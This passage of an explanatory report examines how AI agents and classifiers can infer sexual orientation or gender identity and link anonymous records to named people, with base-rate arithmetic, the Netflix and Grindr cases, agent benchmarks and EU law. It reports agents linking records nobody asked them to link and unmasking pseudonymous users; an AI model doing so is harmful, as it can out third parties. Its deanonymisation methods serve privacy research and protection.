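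That defends the finding, but it doesn't help anyone who might use such a tool on the public. A two-category classifier will put every bisexual person in one category or the other, and many people are bisexual. In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 20% of women reported some attraction to women, while only about 6% of all respondents called themselves gay or lesbian.

### Text

Most of what an agent reads is text, and a language model can infer personal attributes from text without special training. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred attributes such as age, sex, location and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. The study did not test sexual orientation or gender identity. Human readers who had investigated the same profiles supplied the answers that counted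 as correct, so the score partly measures agreement with careful human guesses.

The same study explored chatbots that draw out personal details through harmless-looking questions. It also found that neither the usual ways of anonymising text nor safety training stopped the models from inferring such details.

An informal experiment in 2024 tested whether GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, could infer sexual orientation from writing. The experimenters used 2012 profiles from the dating site OkCupid, whose members wrote short essays about themselves and stated whether they were straight, bisexual or gay. Given about 300 words by one member, the model had to choose among those three answers. It was right 67% of the time, while always answering "straight" would have been right 93% of the time. When the question was whether the member was male or female, the model was right 86% of the time, compared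 with about 50% for always giving the more common answer.

Most of the model's mistakes about orientation must have been labeling straight people bisexual or gay, because the sample had too few other people to account for the mistakes. The prompt made this more likely because it didn't allow "can't tell" as an answer. The essays did contain some information about orientation: when the experimenters rescaled the model's probabilities to match how often it had been right, they were more accurate than assuming the site's average.

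GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and a model from 2026 would probably do better on the same essays, but it would still have to beat 93%.

In a more recent study, *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used much simpler tools. They converted each of more than a million Reddit comments into a list of numbers with a small off-the-shelf program, then trained basic classifiers on these lists to predict whether the writer was male or female, under 25, or from the United States, along with four personality traits. They did not try to predict sexual orientation. Their data included r/ftm, a forum for transgender men, but the results they give for it concern age and personality.

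Agarwalla and Sayer report how much better each classifier did than always guessing the most common answer. They score this with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well a classifier identifies each group. The improvement was about 0.25 for whether the writer was male or female, and slightly less for age and country. In a forum split evenly between men and women, always guessing "man" scores 0.33, so an improvement of 0.25 brings the score to a little under 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for flipping a coin. Some comments also stated the answer directly, with phrases such as "I'm a single male". The study therefore shows that short comments contain traces of who wrote them, but that a single comment reveals little.

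An agent with access to a mailbox has far more evidence than a single comment provides, including what other people write to the user. A 2017 study of public online comments found that the comments people addressed to a user predicted that user's profile, including gender, age and religion, better than the user's own words did. Sam can't control what Ben writes to him, however careful he is in his own messages.

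### From ranking pairs to judging one person

An AUC of 0.81 means that when the classifier is shown one gay man and one straight man, it ranks them correctly 81% of the time. This is easier than what an agent would have to do with two people in an email thread, because the agent doesn't know that exactly one of them is gay. The score therefore doesn't mean that 81% of the classifier's guesses about individuals would be right.

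Suppose a program gives scores to five men. The two gay men get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three straight men get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a gay man with a straight man, and the program ranks the gay man higher in five of them, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. But if it labels every man scoring above 0.5 as gay, it labels two men, and one of them is straight.

Now suppose there are thirty straight men, ten with each of those three scores. The program still ranks 50 of the 60 possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is still 0.83. But the same program now labels eleven men as gay, and ten of them are straight. The result is worse only because gay men make up a smaller share of the group.

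The base rate is the share of a group that has an attribute. Suppose a group has 50 gay people and 950 straight people, so the base rate of being gay is 5%, and a test is right for 80% of each. The test correctly flags 40 of the gay people as gay, but it also wrongly flags 190 of the straight people. Of the 230 people flagged, 17% are gay.

This test classifies 800 of the 1,000 people correctly, while calling everyone straight would be correct for 950. Critics made the same point about the face study. Kosinski and Wang accept it, since about 93% of men are straight on their figures, but respond that overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a test for something uncommon. Someone the 80% test flags is more than three times as likely to be gay as a person picked at random (17% compared with 5%), so the test provides information, but far too little to justify saying that the person is gay.

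A better test helps, but less than one might expect. The table shows the results for a group of 10,000 people, 500 of whom are gay.

| How often the test is right, for both groups | Gay people it flags | Straight people it flags | Share of flagged people who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 90% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

How often a guess is right depends on the base rate as much as on the test. If half the people in a group are gay, as might be true of an LGBTQ choir, 80% of those flagged by the 80% test are gay. The base rate also depends on the question. If an agent asks whether a woman is attracted to women at all, the survey's figure of 20% applies, and half of the women the test flags would be attracted to women.

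### What stronger evidence looks like

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives a quick way to weigh a single clue:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (how common the clue is among gay people ÷ how common it is among straight people)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. With 50 gay people in 1,000, the starting odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The 80% test flags 80% of gay people and 20% of straight people, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 19, or 17%, as before. A clue must be 19 times as common among gay people as among straight people to raise the odds to even.

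A clue can be strong evidence even if it is uncommon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of gay men's mailboxes contain a booking for one double room in two men's names, compared with 1% of straight men's, since friends sometimes share a room to save money. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the booking raises the probability that a man is gay from 5% to just over half, although four in five gay men would have no such booking. On these numbers, Sam's Lisbon confirmation is better evidence than any taste in music, but an agent that concluded a man was gay from such a booking alone would still be wrong about half the time.

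More clues raise the odds further, and if they are independent you can multiply their likelihood ratios. Three independent clues with a ratio of 4 each would raise the probability from 5% to 77%. But clues in a mailbox are often not independent. The two years of photographs with Ben add less to the hotel booking than they seem to, because a straight friend close enough to share a hotel room with Sam would probably be in them too. An agent that counts each sign of the same friendship as independent evidence will become far too confident.

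A message in which Sam calls Ben his boyfriend is much stronger evidence, because straight men rarely write such a message except as a joke. The agent hardly has to infer anything when Sam has said this himself.

Weak tests can still do harm. An agent usually has to judge the particular person it has been asked about, but someone who wants to find gay people can search a large group and keep only the highest scores. Kosinski and Wang give an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. Police in a country that punishes homosexuality could work down such a list. If they stopped after ten men, missing the other 61 gay men would not deter them, and arresting one straight man might not either.

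### Guesses about gender identity

None of the studies of friends, likes, faces and text described above tried to predict whether someone is transgender. Several predicted whether a person was male or female, and the likes model did this very well, with an AUC of 0.93. An agent could misuse a prediction like that by concluding that a writer must be a transgender woman because the writing looks like a woman's but the records list the writer as male.

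A conflict between a program's guess at someone's gender identity and their recorded sex is a poor reason to infer that they are transgender, because few people are. In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, just under 1% of respondents were transgender. If a program guesses correctly for 90% of transgender people and 90% of everyone else, then among 1,000 people, 10 of them transgender, its guess will conflict with the recorded sex of 9 transgender people and 99 others. Only about 8% of those 108 people are transgender.

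Alex's new first name and clinic appointments are a different kind of evidence, and the studies above don't measure how strong it is. The formula shows that, with a base rate of 1% (starting odds of 1 to 99), these clues together would have to be 99 times as common among transgender people as among other people to give a 50% chance that Alex is transgender.

### People who have not come out

A correct guess could do the most harm to people who have told nobody, and most of these studies could not test their methods on them. Researchers need to know who is gay to mark a guess right or wrong, and they usually rely on what people have declared on a profile. Jernigan and Mistree's ten men came closest, since they had not declared anything on Facebook, but the students knew that they were gay. Kosinski and Wang argue that people looking for partners on a dating site have little reason to lie about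 their orientation. That makes the labels more reliable for people on the site, but we learn nothing from it about people who would never join one.

Research on political views suggests how large the difference could be. Hinds and Joinson describe a study of Twitter users by Cohen and Ruths, in which software identified political side with 91% accuracy for American politicians, 84% for users who stated their politics on their profiles, and 68% for users who merely mentioned politics often. A classifier trained on the politicians and tested on the last group was right only 11% of the time. Sexual orientation may not follow the same pattern, but a method that learns from openly gay people could easily do worse on people who hide their orientation.

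A mailbox might reverse this. People show likes, profile pictures and Reddit comments to others, so someone hiding their sexual orientation or gender identity can choose them with care. Hotel confirmations and private messages are not meant for an audience, so a man who has kept every sign of a boyfriend off his public profiles may still have many in his inbox. An agent he has asked to find a flight time can read them all.

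## Linking records to a named person

Linkage means matching records from different sources to the same named person. It differs from guessing an attribute because one of the records may already state the sensitive fact. Suppose a woman writes on a forum, under a pseudonym, that she is transgender and hasn't told her colleagues. Her only protection is that readers don't know who she is. An agent that connects the pseudonym to her name outs her without inferring anything about her gender.

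If an agent links the post to the wrong woman, it attributes to her a plain statement she never made, which people may find harder to dismiss than a program's guess.

Linkage is closely related to gathering scattered facts about a person whose name is already known. Mireshghallah and Li list such gathering separately from guessing attributes. In their example, ChatGPT's research agent found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Guessing attributes can also help with linkage. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues built agents that collect sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts. The resulting profiles have no names, but each attribute reduces the number of people a profile could describe.

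A few facts can be enough to single out one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites well-known findings that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans, and that knowing where someone was at four different times singles out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers. The data included films, ratings and dates but no names. Netflix assured customers that they probably couldn't find even their own records.

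Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their program compared a few ratings that someone might know about a subscriber with every record in the data, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It declared a match only if the best candidate scored well above the second best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough, and someone could learn that much by chatting with a colleague about films.

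Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the program on a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, a website where people rate films publicly. It matched two of them to Netflix records. For one of the two, the best candidate record scored 28 standard deviations above the next, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than two. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that the sample is too small to estimate how many users the program could identify.

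They wrote that a match could expose someone's political or even sexual preferences. But a list of films does not include anyone's sexual orientation. People would have to guess it from the films, and that guess is about as uncertain as one from Facebook likes. A near-certain match does not make the guess any better, though it does give people a named person to suspect.

In December 2009, a lesbian mother using the name Jane Doe and other customers sued Netflix in a federal court in California. According to Courthouse News, the complaint used the term "Brokeback Mountain Factor", after the film about two men in love, to describe how people's rentals can reveal things they want to keep private. FindLaw's *Netflix Sued for "Borking" Consumers* quotes her fear that being outed would damage her livelihood and her children's ability "to live peaceful lives". The suit sought more than $2,500 for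 each of over two million customers, The Advocate (2009) reported. The suit relied on a federal law that forbids video rental firms to disclose what their customers watch.

Doe argued that the data put her at risk of being identified, and she kept her name out of the case.

Netflix was meanwhile planning a second contest, with data that would include customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes. Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* urged the company to cancel it. According to Digital Media Wire, in March 2010 Netflix settled the suit, reached an understanding with the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and dropped the contest. Because of the settlement, the court never decided whether publishing the ratings had broken the law.

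### A priest's phone

Jeffrey Burrill resigned on 20 July 2021 as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, a post that made him in effect the highest-ranking American cleric who was not a bishop. The same day, The Pillar, an online Catholic newsletter, said in *Pillar Investigates* (2021) that a phone it connected to Burrill had used the gay dating app Grindr almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020.

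The Pillar had obtained the data from a commercial vendor. Such data contain a number for each phone but no names. The newsletter attributed one phone to Burrill because the phone had regularly been at his home and office, at meetings he attended and at his family's properties. In *A Catholic Priest's Alleged Grindr Outing and Data Privacy* (Carlisle, 2021), Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, calls the protection people get from this kind of anonymising "a facade".

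The data did not include a name, but they showed which app the phone had used, so nobody had to weigh up weak clues about Burrill's sexual orientation. The Pillar accused Burrill of "serial sexual misconduct" without addressing the data's limits. Boorstein and Kelly (2023), who investigated the case for the Washington Post, point out that app data show when and where a phone used an app, but not whether its owner talked to or met anyone.

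Boorstein and Kelly traced the project to Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, a nonprofit in Denver. The group had spent at least $4 million and approached more than a dozen bishops with information about priests and seminarians. The data came from four apps used by gay men and from OkCupid. Two people who knew the project told the reporters that some of the men behind it had also been involved in outing Burrill.

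Those involved disagreed about what to do with the names. Some wanted to out the men publicly. Others preferred to monitor them, confront them without revealing how they knew, or keep them from rising in the church. One source said that priests might miss promotions without learning why. Privately telling a bishop that a priest is gay is still outing, since the bishop may control the priest's whole career.

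The group's president, Jayd Henricks, wrote that its work was about harmful behaviour, not whether priests were gay or straight. Gerald Murray, a priest and canon lawyer who approved of Burrill's exposure, argued that celibacy is a public promise, so breaking it is a public matter. The argument for outing hypocritical politicians is similar, but it concerns a particular person and what he has done. The Denver group looked for priests among the users of dating apps, so it had no reason to suspect any particular man until it had searched his movements.

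Burrill went on extended leave, and in June 2022 his bishop put him in charge of a parish. In 2024 he sued Grindr. The suit alleges that the Denver group bought his Grindr data and passed them to The Pillar, according to the Washington Blade. In the Washington Post's *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says* (2024), his lawyer called it "reprehensible" to forcibly take away someone's choice of whether to come out. Grindr said in 2021 that it did not believe the data had come from the app, and later said it had stopped sharing users' locations in early 2020. In April 2025 a Los Angeles judge sent the dispute to private arbitration, as reported in *Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app Grindr* (2025).

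### Agents that match records

Two specialists had to design an algorithm for the Netflix match, and the search for priests cost millions of dollars. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could link records without specialists or large budgets. The tests used old data releases, an artificial benchmark, and records of people talking to AI systems.

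The Netflix test used 1,000 subscribers drawn at random. An agent received between two and eight of one subscriber's ratings and had to find that subscriber's record among the 1,000. Half the ratings it received were deliberately changed by one star, and the dates were shifted by up to three weeks. The agent could run code but not search the web, and it received only general instructions. The older method is Narayanan and Shmatikov's, with two settings for how far apart dates could be.

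| Ratings given | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

GPT-5 found the right anonymous record in 79.2% of cases, the study's headline figure. The study describes this as the share of identities that the agent reconstructed, though no names were involved. Only GPT-5 did much better than the older method, and only with two ratings. With two ratings, Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method, and its results varied widely between samples. According to Ko and colleagues, Claude often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 made better use of small differences in dates and ratings. With more ratings, the main difference from the older method is that nobody had to design the agent's method.

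The older method scored 56% here, lower than the 68% that Narayanan and Shmatikov reported for two ratings, even though their data contained 480 times as many people. Their test used exact ratings and more accurate dates, so the quality of the clues can matter more than the number of candidates.

The second old release was a set of search histories that AOL published in 2006 without users' names. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for themselves, then chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. A Gemini agent with web access proposed names, and the researchers could corroborate ten of them from public evidence. Because they had picked promising histories, the success rate would probably be lower for AOL's users in general. But a search history may contain questions that the user has never asked another person, such as whether they are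 gay, and identifying the user links all of those questions to their name.

### Linkage that nobody asked for

The InferLink benchmark tests whether agents link anonymous records to people when the task doesn't require it. Each case has two invented tables of ten people, one anonymous and one identified, and exactly one person appears in both. The researchers changed only the request. In one version, the user asks an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In another, the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables. In the third, the user names a customer and asks for that customer's anonymous record.

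| Share of 60 cases in which the agent found the person | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

So linkage did occur without a request, though how often depended heavily on the model. An agent comparing reviews with spending can match people across the tables, and it may then mention whom it matched. Suppose a company gives an agent its personnel files and an anonymous staff survey, and asks whether people with flexible hours are happier. One respondent has ticked "transgender" and given a department and start year that fit only one employee. An agent that matches the rows has outed that employee to whoever reads its working, even though the company wanted only an average.

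The agents rarely refused. None refused an ordinary question, and Claude 4.5 almost never refused even when asked to find a particular person. GPT-5 refused most often, in a quarter of cases, when the user named a person and the tables contained places and times. Ko and colleagues suggest that these requests looked more like tracking someone than like routine analysis.

Adding written instructions not to link records greatly reduced linkage. For ordinary questions, Claude's linkage rate fell from 77% to 7%, while its task completion rate fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked for a particular person, its linkage rate fell from 98% to 3%, but its completion rate fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's linkage rate fell by a similar amount, and its completion rate fell by only five percentage points. Some loss is hard to avoid in these cases, because the instructions require the agent to refuse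 what the user requested.

### Naming people from what they write

People reveal more about themselves in ordinary writing than in Netflix ratings. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an agent with web access. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

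In two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52% of the users, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were right. Lermen and colleagues also built a system for matching accounts in bulk. When they required 99% of its matches to be correct, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the older methods. At the same standard, it linked only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums, possibly because people discussing films say little about their jobs or where they live.

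Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not hiding. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to unmask anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was hiding. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to real pseudonymous accounts. Even if it does, a name the agent gives for one of those accounts would be less trustworthy. If the agent had made the same 25 mistakes but correctly identified only a tenth as many people, about 23, more than half of its names would have been wrong.

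Both teams tried to identify people in one set of genuinely anonymous records, interviews with 125 scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues selected 33 who discussed their past research and judged that their agent had identified nine. Ko and colleagues identified six, as Li had in an earlier study. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check these figures. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify, because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names.

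In a study by Ko and colleagues, an agent correctly named one person from 30 ordinary ChatGPT conversations with names and addresses masked. The combination of topic, workplace, location and timing of events identified the person, rather than any single remark. The researchers could confirm the identification because the chats came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. Most of the other conversations supported only a rough description.

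### Small pools and untested attributes

These tests counted matched records or names. They did not measure how often linkage reveals someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, or how often people who are hiding their orientation leave enough detail to be found. Such a person may keep an account for that one subject and never mention work, or may write there at length because it is the only place they can. This gap may exist partly because few researchers study this kind of harm. Mireshghallah and Li found that less than 8% of 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 dealt with attribute inference, leaks by agents, or the gathering of scattered facts.

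The limited number of candidates is another reason for caution. Finding one record among 1,000, or one person in a table of ten, is easier than finding a stranger among millions. The Netflix test for agents also included the right record every time. Narayanan and Shmatikov had made their task harder by deleting the target's record in some runs, and their program usually detected that it was missing. Ko and colleagues did not report such a test for agents.

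For a personal agent, though, a small pool of candidates is realistic. Sam's assistant can compare the author of a forum post with Sam's contacts, many of whom it knows a lot about. If Sam asks it to summarise a local forum, it might notice that one pseudonymous writer, who says they are transgender, has the same job as Alex and missed work on the same days. But if those details fit five people in the city, and Alex is the only one Sam knows, the chance that Alex wrote the post is one in five. An agent that looks only among Sam's contacts would find a single match and could mistake it for proof.

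## What the law says about inferred sensitive data

If Sam's assistant wrongly concluded that Alex wrote the forum post, EU data protection law would still apply to that conclusion. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, even if it is false. It applies to almost everything an organisation can do with that information, including storing it, consulting it, combining it with other records and passing it on. An assistant that infers, stores, uses or discloses someone's sexual orientation is therefore processing personal data at every step.

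### The ban and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include health, religion, political opinions and "sex life or sexual orientation", but not gender identity.

There are ten exceptions, most of which concern settings such as medical care, employment law or court proceedings. A personal assistant can rely mainly on two, which apply when the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly" made the data public. The European Commission mentions both in its advice to the public.

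Consent has to be specific and freely given. Someone who connects a mailbox to get better restaurant suggestions has agreed to have it searched, but not obviously to have their sexual orientation inferred. People can only consent for themselves, so the mailbox's owner cannot consent on behalf of others mentioned in the emails.

Whether data are manifestly public depends on what the person did, not on what others can find out. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, ruled on this in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. As LexisNexis' *Schrems v Meta (CJEU)* (2025) explains, the Court decided that merely visiting a website or app does not make a user's data manifestly public. A man therefore does not make his orientation manifestly public merely by opening a gay dating app.

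### A partner's name

The leading case on inference is the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called C-184/20. It concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of bodies receiving public money to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. The Chief Official Ethics Commission published most of each declaration on its website. One of these heads, known in the case as OT, did not file a declaration, and the commission found OT in breach of the law. OT challenged the decision, and a court in Vilnius referred two questions to the CJEU.

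The Vilnius court first asked whether the state could publish these declarations at all. The CJEU accepted that fighting corruption was very important, but found that putting partners' names online seemed to go beyond what was strictly necessary. The state could have published the word "spouse" or "partner" instead, along with that person's relevant interests. Ben's name would come off the holiday calendar by the same reasoning.

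The other question was whether a partner's name could be special-category data. The Court agreed that the name is not inherently sensitive, but a reader can work out both partners' sexual orientation from it. The Court therefore had to decide whether Article 9 covers data that reveal an attribute only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

The wording of Article 9 gave some support to a narrow reading. It bans processing data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, which easily includes data that reveal them indirectly. For health and sexual orientation, it uses the word "concerning", which suggests a closer link. *What is in a name*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, sets out this reading, under which the names Max, Alex and Pat do not in themselves concern anybody's sexual orientation.

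The Court rejected the distinction between data "concerning" a trait and data that "reveal" it. The GDPR defines "data concerning health" as data that "reveal" information about someone's health status, so it does not treat the two words as very different. The Court also reasoned that Article 9 is meant to give extra protection where processing could seriously intrude on private life, and that this protection would lose much of its effect if it did not cover indirect evidence. It concluded that publishing data liable to disclose sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing special-category data.

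The court's formal answer covers only publication on a public authority's website, but its reasoning refers to processing in general. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reads the judgment as covering any data from which someone could deduce a sensitive attribute. On that reading, Sam's hotel confirmation is special-category data about both Sam and Ben.

Lithuanian surnames usually show whether a person is a man or a woman, so OT's case required very little deduction. Much of the evidence in a mailbox is weaker. The CJEU dealt with uncertain evidence in October 2024 in Lindenapotheke, a German case about medicines sold online. It held that a customer's order is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. It did not say how low the probability can go. A booking for one double room may be enough, but liking Britney Spears probably isn't.

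### Being on Grindr

Norwegian authorities have applied Article 9 of the GDPR to the mere fact that someone uses the gay dating app Grindr. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. Its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined Grindr 65 million kroner in December 2021 for giving users' data to advertising partners. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Norway* (2026), Grindr lost before an appeals board and two courts and did not appeal further.

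The data included an app ID, so advertisers could tell that the person was using Grindr. The Oslo District Court said that the fact that someone is a registered user is itself information about their "sexual relationships or sexual orientation", as quoted in heise online's *Data protection*. To show how sensitive this information is, heise online cites the American group that wanted to report gay priests to the Catholic Church.

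Grindr argued that its users had consented. Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* reports that the appeal court found the consent invalid. Users had to consent to use the app, so they had no real choice, and the seven-and-a-half-page privacy policy did not make clear who would receive the data.

On 2 October 2026 Datatilsynet issued a larger fine, of 92 million kroner, against Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft. Xandr took part in the automated auctions that decide which ads Grindr users see. According to *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Xandr had processed an advertising ID, an IP address and the fact that the person was using Grindr. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, but Datatilsynet said each company sharing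 responsibility must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing. Xandr had three weeks to appeal (Chen, 2026, *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million for allegedly misusing Grindr user*).

In 2021, Norway's Datatilsynet reasoned that using Grindr strongly indicates that someone belongs to a sexual minority, as reported in ITPro's *Grindr given €6.5 million GDPR fine for selling special category user data*. It did not treat as a defence the uncertainty that arises because some users are straight and some are transgender people whose orientation the app does not show. An assistant that finds a Grindr receipt in a mailbox has the same kind of evidence.

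Both fines came years after the data had spread. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained about Xandr in 2020, but the fine came in 2026 and was paid to the state, so a user outed by the data in the meantime gained nothing from it.

### Does this make almost all data sensitive?

Critics object that the CJEU's reading turns ordinary records into special-category data. Article 9 protects straight people's orientation too, so any wedding announcement reveals a protected attribute. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, and a photograph of someone in a wheelchair can reveal information about their health. If every organisation holding such data needs explicit consent or another exception, many routinely break the law, and regulators can choose which ones to punish. Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, described the judgment in C-184/20 as interpreting the GDPR "very broadly".

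The best argument for the Court's reading is that a narrower one would be very easy to evade. A company could infer from people's likes who is gay, label the group "segment 12" and sell advertising aimed at it, without any record containing the word "gay". Article 9 would then not apply, even though the company and the advertisers would know what the label meant.

Some lawyers would keep the broad definition but apply it only when an organisation means to learn the sensitive fact. Article 9 would then cover a company building a "gay travellers" list but not a hotel that stores two names. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has taken a similar approach in its guidance, based on how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. This would solve much of the problem, but the CJEU ruled it out for the EU in the 2023 Meta case,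 holding that the ban applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company set out to obtain it.

The Court has instead sometimes adjusted what an organisation must do. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about Google's search results, it held that Article 9 applies to a search engine, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google must consider whether a page contains sensitive data when someone asks it to remove a link to that page, but it does not have to check every page in advance.

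This approach is sensible for a company that stores mail and cannot know what every message implies, but it is less useful for one whose agent reads the messages and records what they imply. Before language models, a person usually needed time and a reason to deduce someone's sexual orientation from their mailbox. An agent can do it while working on another task, and the provider decides whether the inference is saved to memory.

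### Speaking in public

Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook showed him advertising aimed at gay people, although his profile did not mention his sexual orientation. He had also spoken about his orientation at a public panel discussion. The Austrian supreme court asked whether that public statement allowed Meta, which owns Facebook, to use other data about his orientation for advertising.

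In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), the CJEU ruled that even if Schrems had made his sexual orientation manifestly public at a panel, his statement there did not authorise Meta to collect other data about his orientation from partner websites and apps and analyse them to choose his advertisements. He may well have done so, but the Court left that question to the Austrian judges, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems*.

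Suppose Ben has given a newspaper interview about being gay. An assistant could summarise the interview if asked. But its provider could not rely on the interview to search Sam's photos and messages for more about Ben's orientation, because the exception covers only what Ben published.

The same judgment limits how much data a platform may collect, even when the data aren't sensitive. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. The Court held that a platform cannot gather and analyse personal data for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. A provider that wanted to use years of mail for targeted advertising would face the same restriction.

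### Gender identity

Article 9 protects information about gender identity only when it also falls into a listed category, most likely health. The GDPR's definition of health data includes the use of health care services, so records of hormone treatment or an appointment at a gender clinic are special-category data. A transgender man who has changed his name but never seen a doctor about his gender identity has no such records, and his new name is harder to classify as special-category data.

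Alex's clinic appointments are health data even if Alex has epilepsy and is not transgender, so Article 9 protects them whatever the assistant concludes. The changed first name alone may be ordinary personal data. A note saying "Alex is probably transgender" is harder to classify. One could argue that it concerns health because the assistant based it on the appointments, or that a law meant to protect the most sensitive parts of private life should cover it anyway. The CJEU has decided two important cases about gender identity since the start of 2025 and based both on the GDPR's general rules.

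In the first case, the French railway company SNCF Connect required customers buying train tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained that a passenger's title was not needed for a train journey. The French data protection authority rejected the complaint, and the case eventually went to the CJEU. *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the court's press release on case C-394/23, states that personalising messages by a customer's presumed gender identity is not "objectively indispensable" to a contract for a train journey, because the company could address everyone in neutral terms. SNCF Connect also could not rely on its own business interest if, among other things, customers' rights outweighed that interest, in particular where there was a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

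An agent that books a ticket for a colleague should have no reason to work out whether the colleague is a man or a woman. If a form requires a title, the agent can ask which one to use.

The other case, C-247/23, concerned VP, an Iranian refugee in Hungary. Hungary granted VP asylum in 2014 because of VP's transgender identity, based on medical evidence that VP was a man, but recorded VP as female in the asylum register. When VP asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because VP had not proved they had undergone surgery. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the Court held that the authority must correct inaccurate data about gender identity and can never demand proof of surgery. Whether the data are accurate depends on why the authority collected them. If it collected them to identify VP, the register should apparently show the gender in which VP lived.

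The official summary of the CJEU's judgment in *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025) lists the GDPR's articles on accuracy, correction and restrictions among its keywords, but not Article 9. The right to correction applies to any personal data, so Alex could use it to have a false note in an assistant's memory corrected.

### Faces and the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their sexual orientation, sex life, race, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. Biometric data here means personal data that comes from technically processing someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of walking. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

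The ban would cover a commercial version of Wang and Kosinski's face classifier, whether the classifier relied on bone structure or grooming. It would also cover a classifier that didn't work, because the ban depends on a system's purpose. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some sorting of biometric data by law enforcement.

The ban doesn't cover text because the content of a message isn't biometric data. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines make this distinction for another prohibited practice, inferring emotions at work or school. Under the guidelines, software uses biometric data if it infers emotions from how someone types, but not if it infers them from what the person wrote. By the same reasoning, the ban doesn't cover Facebook likes, hotel bookings or lists of friends.

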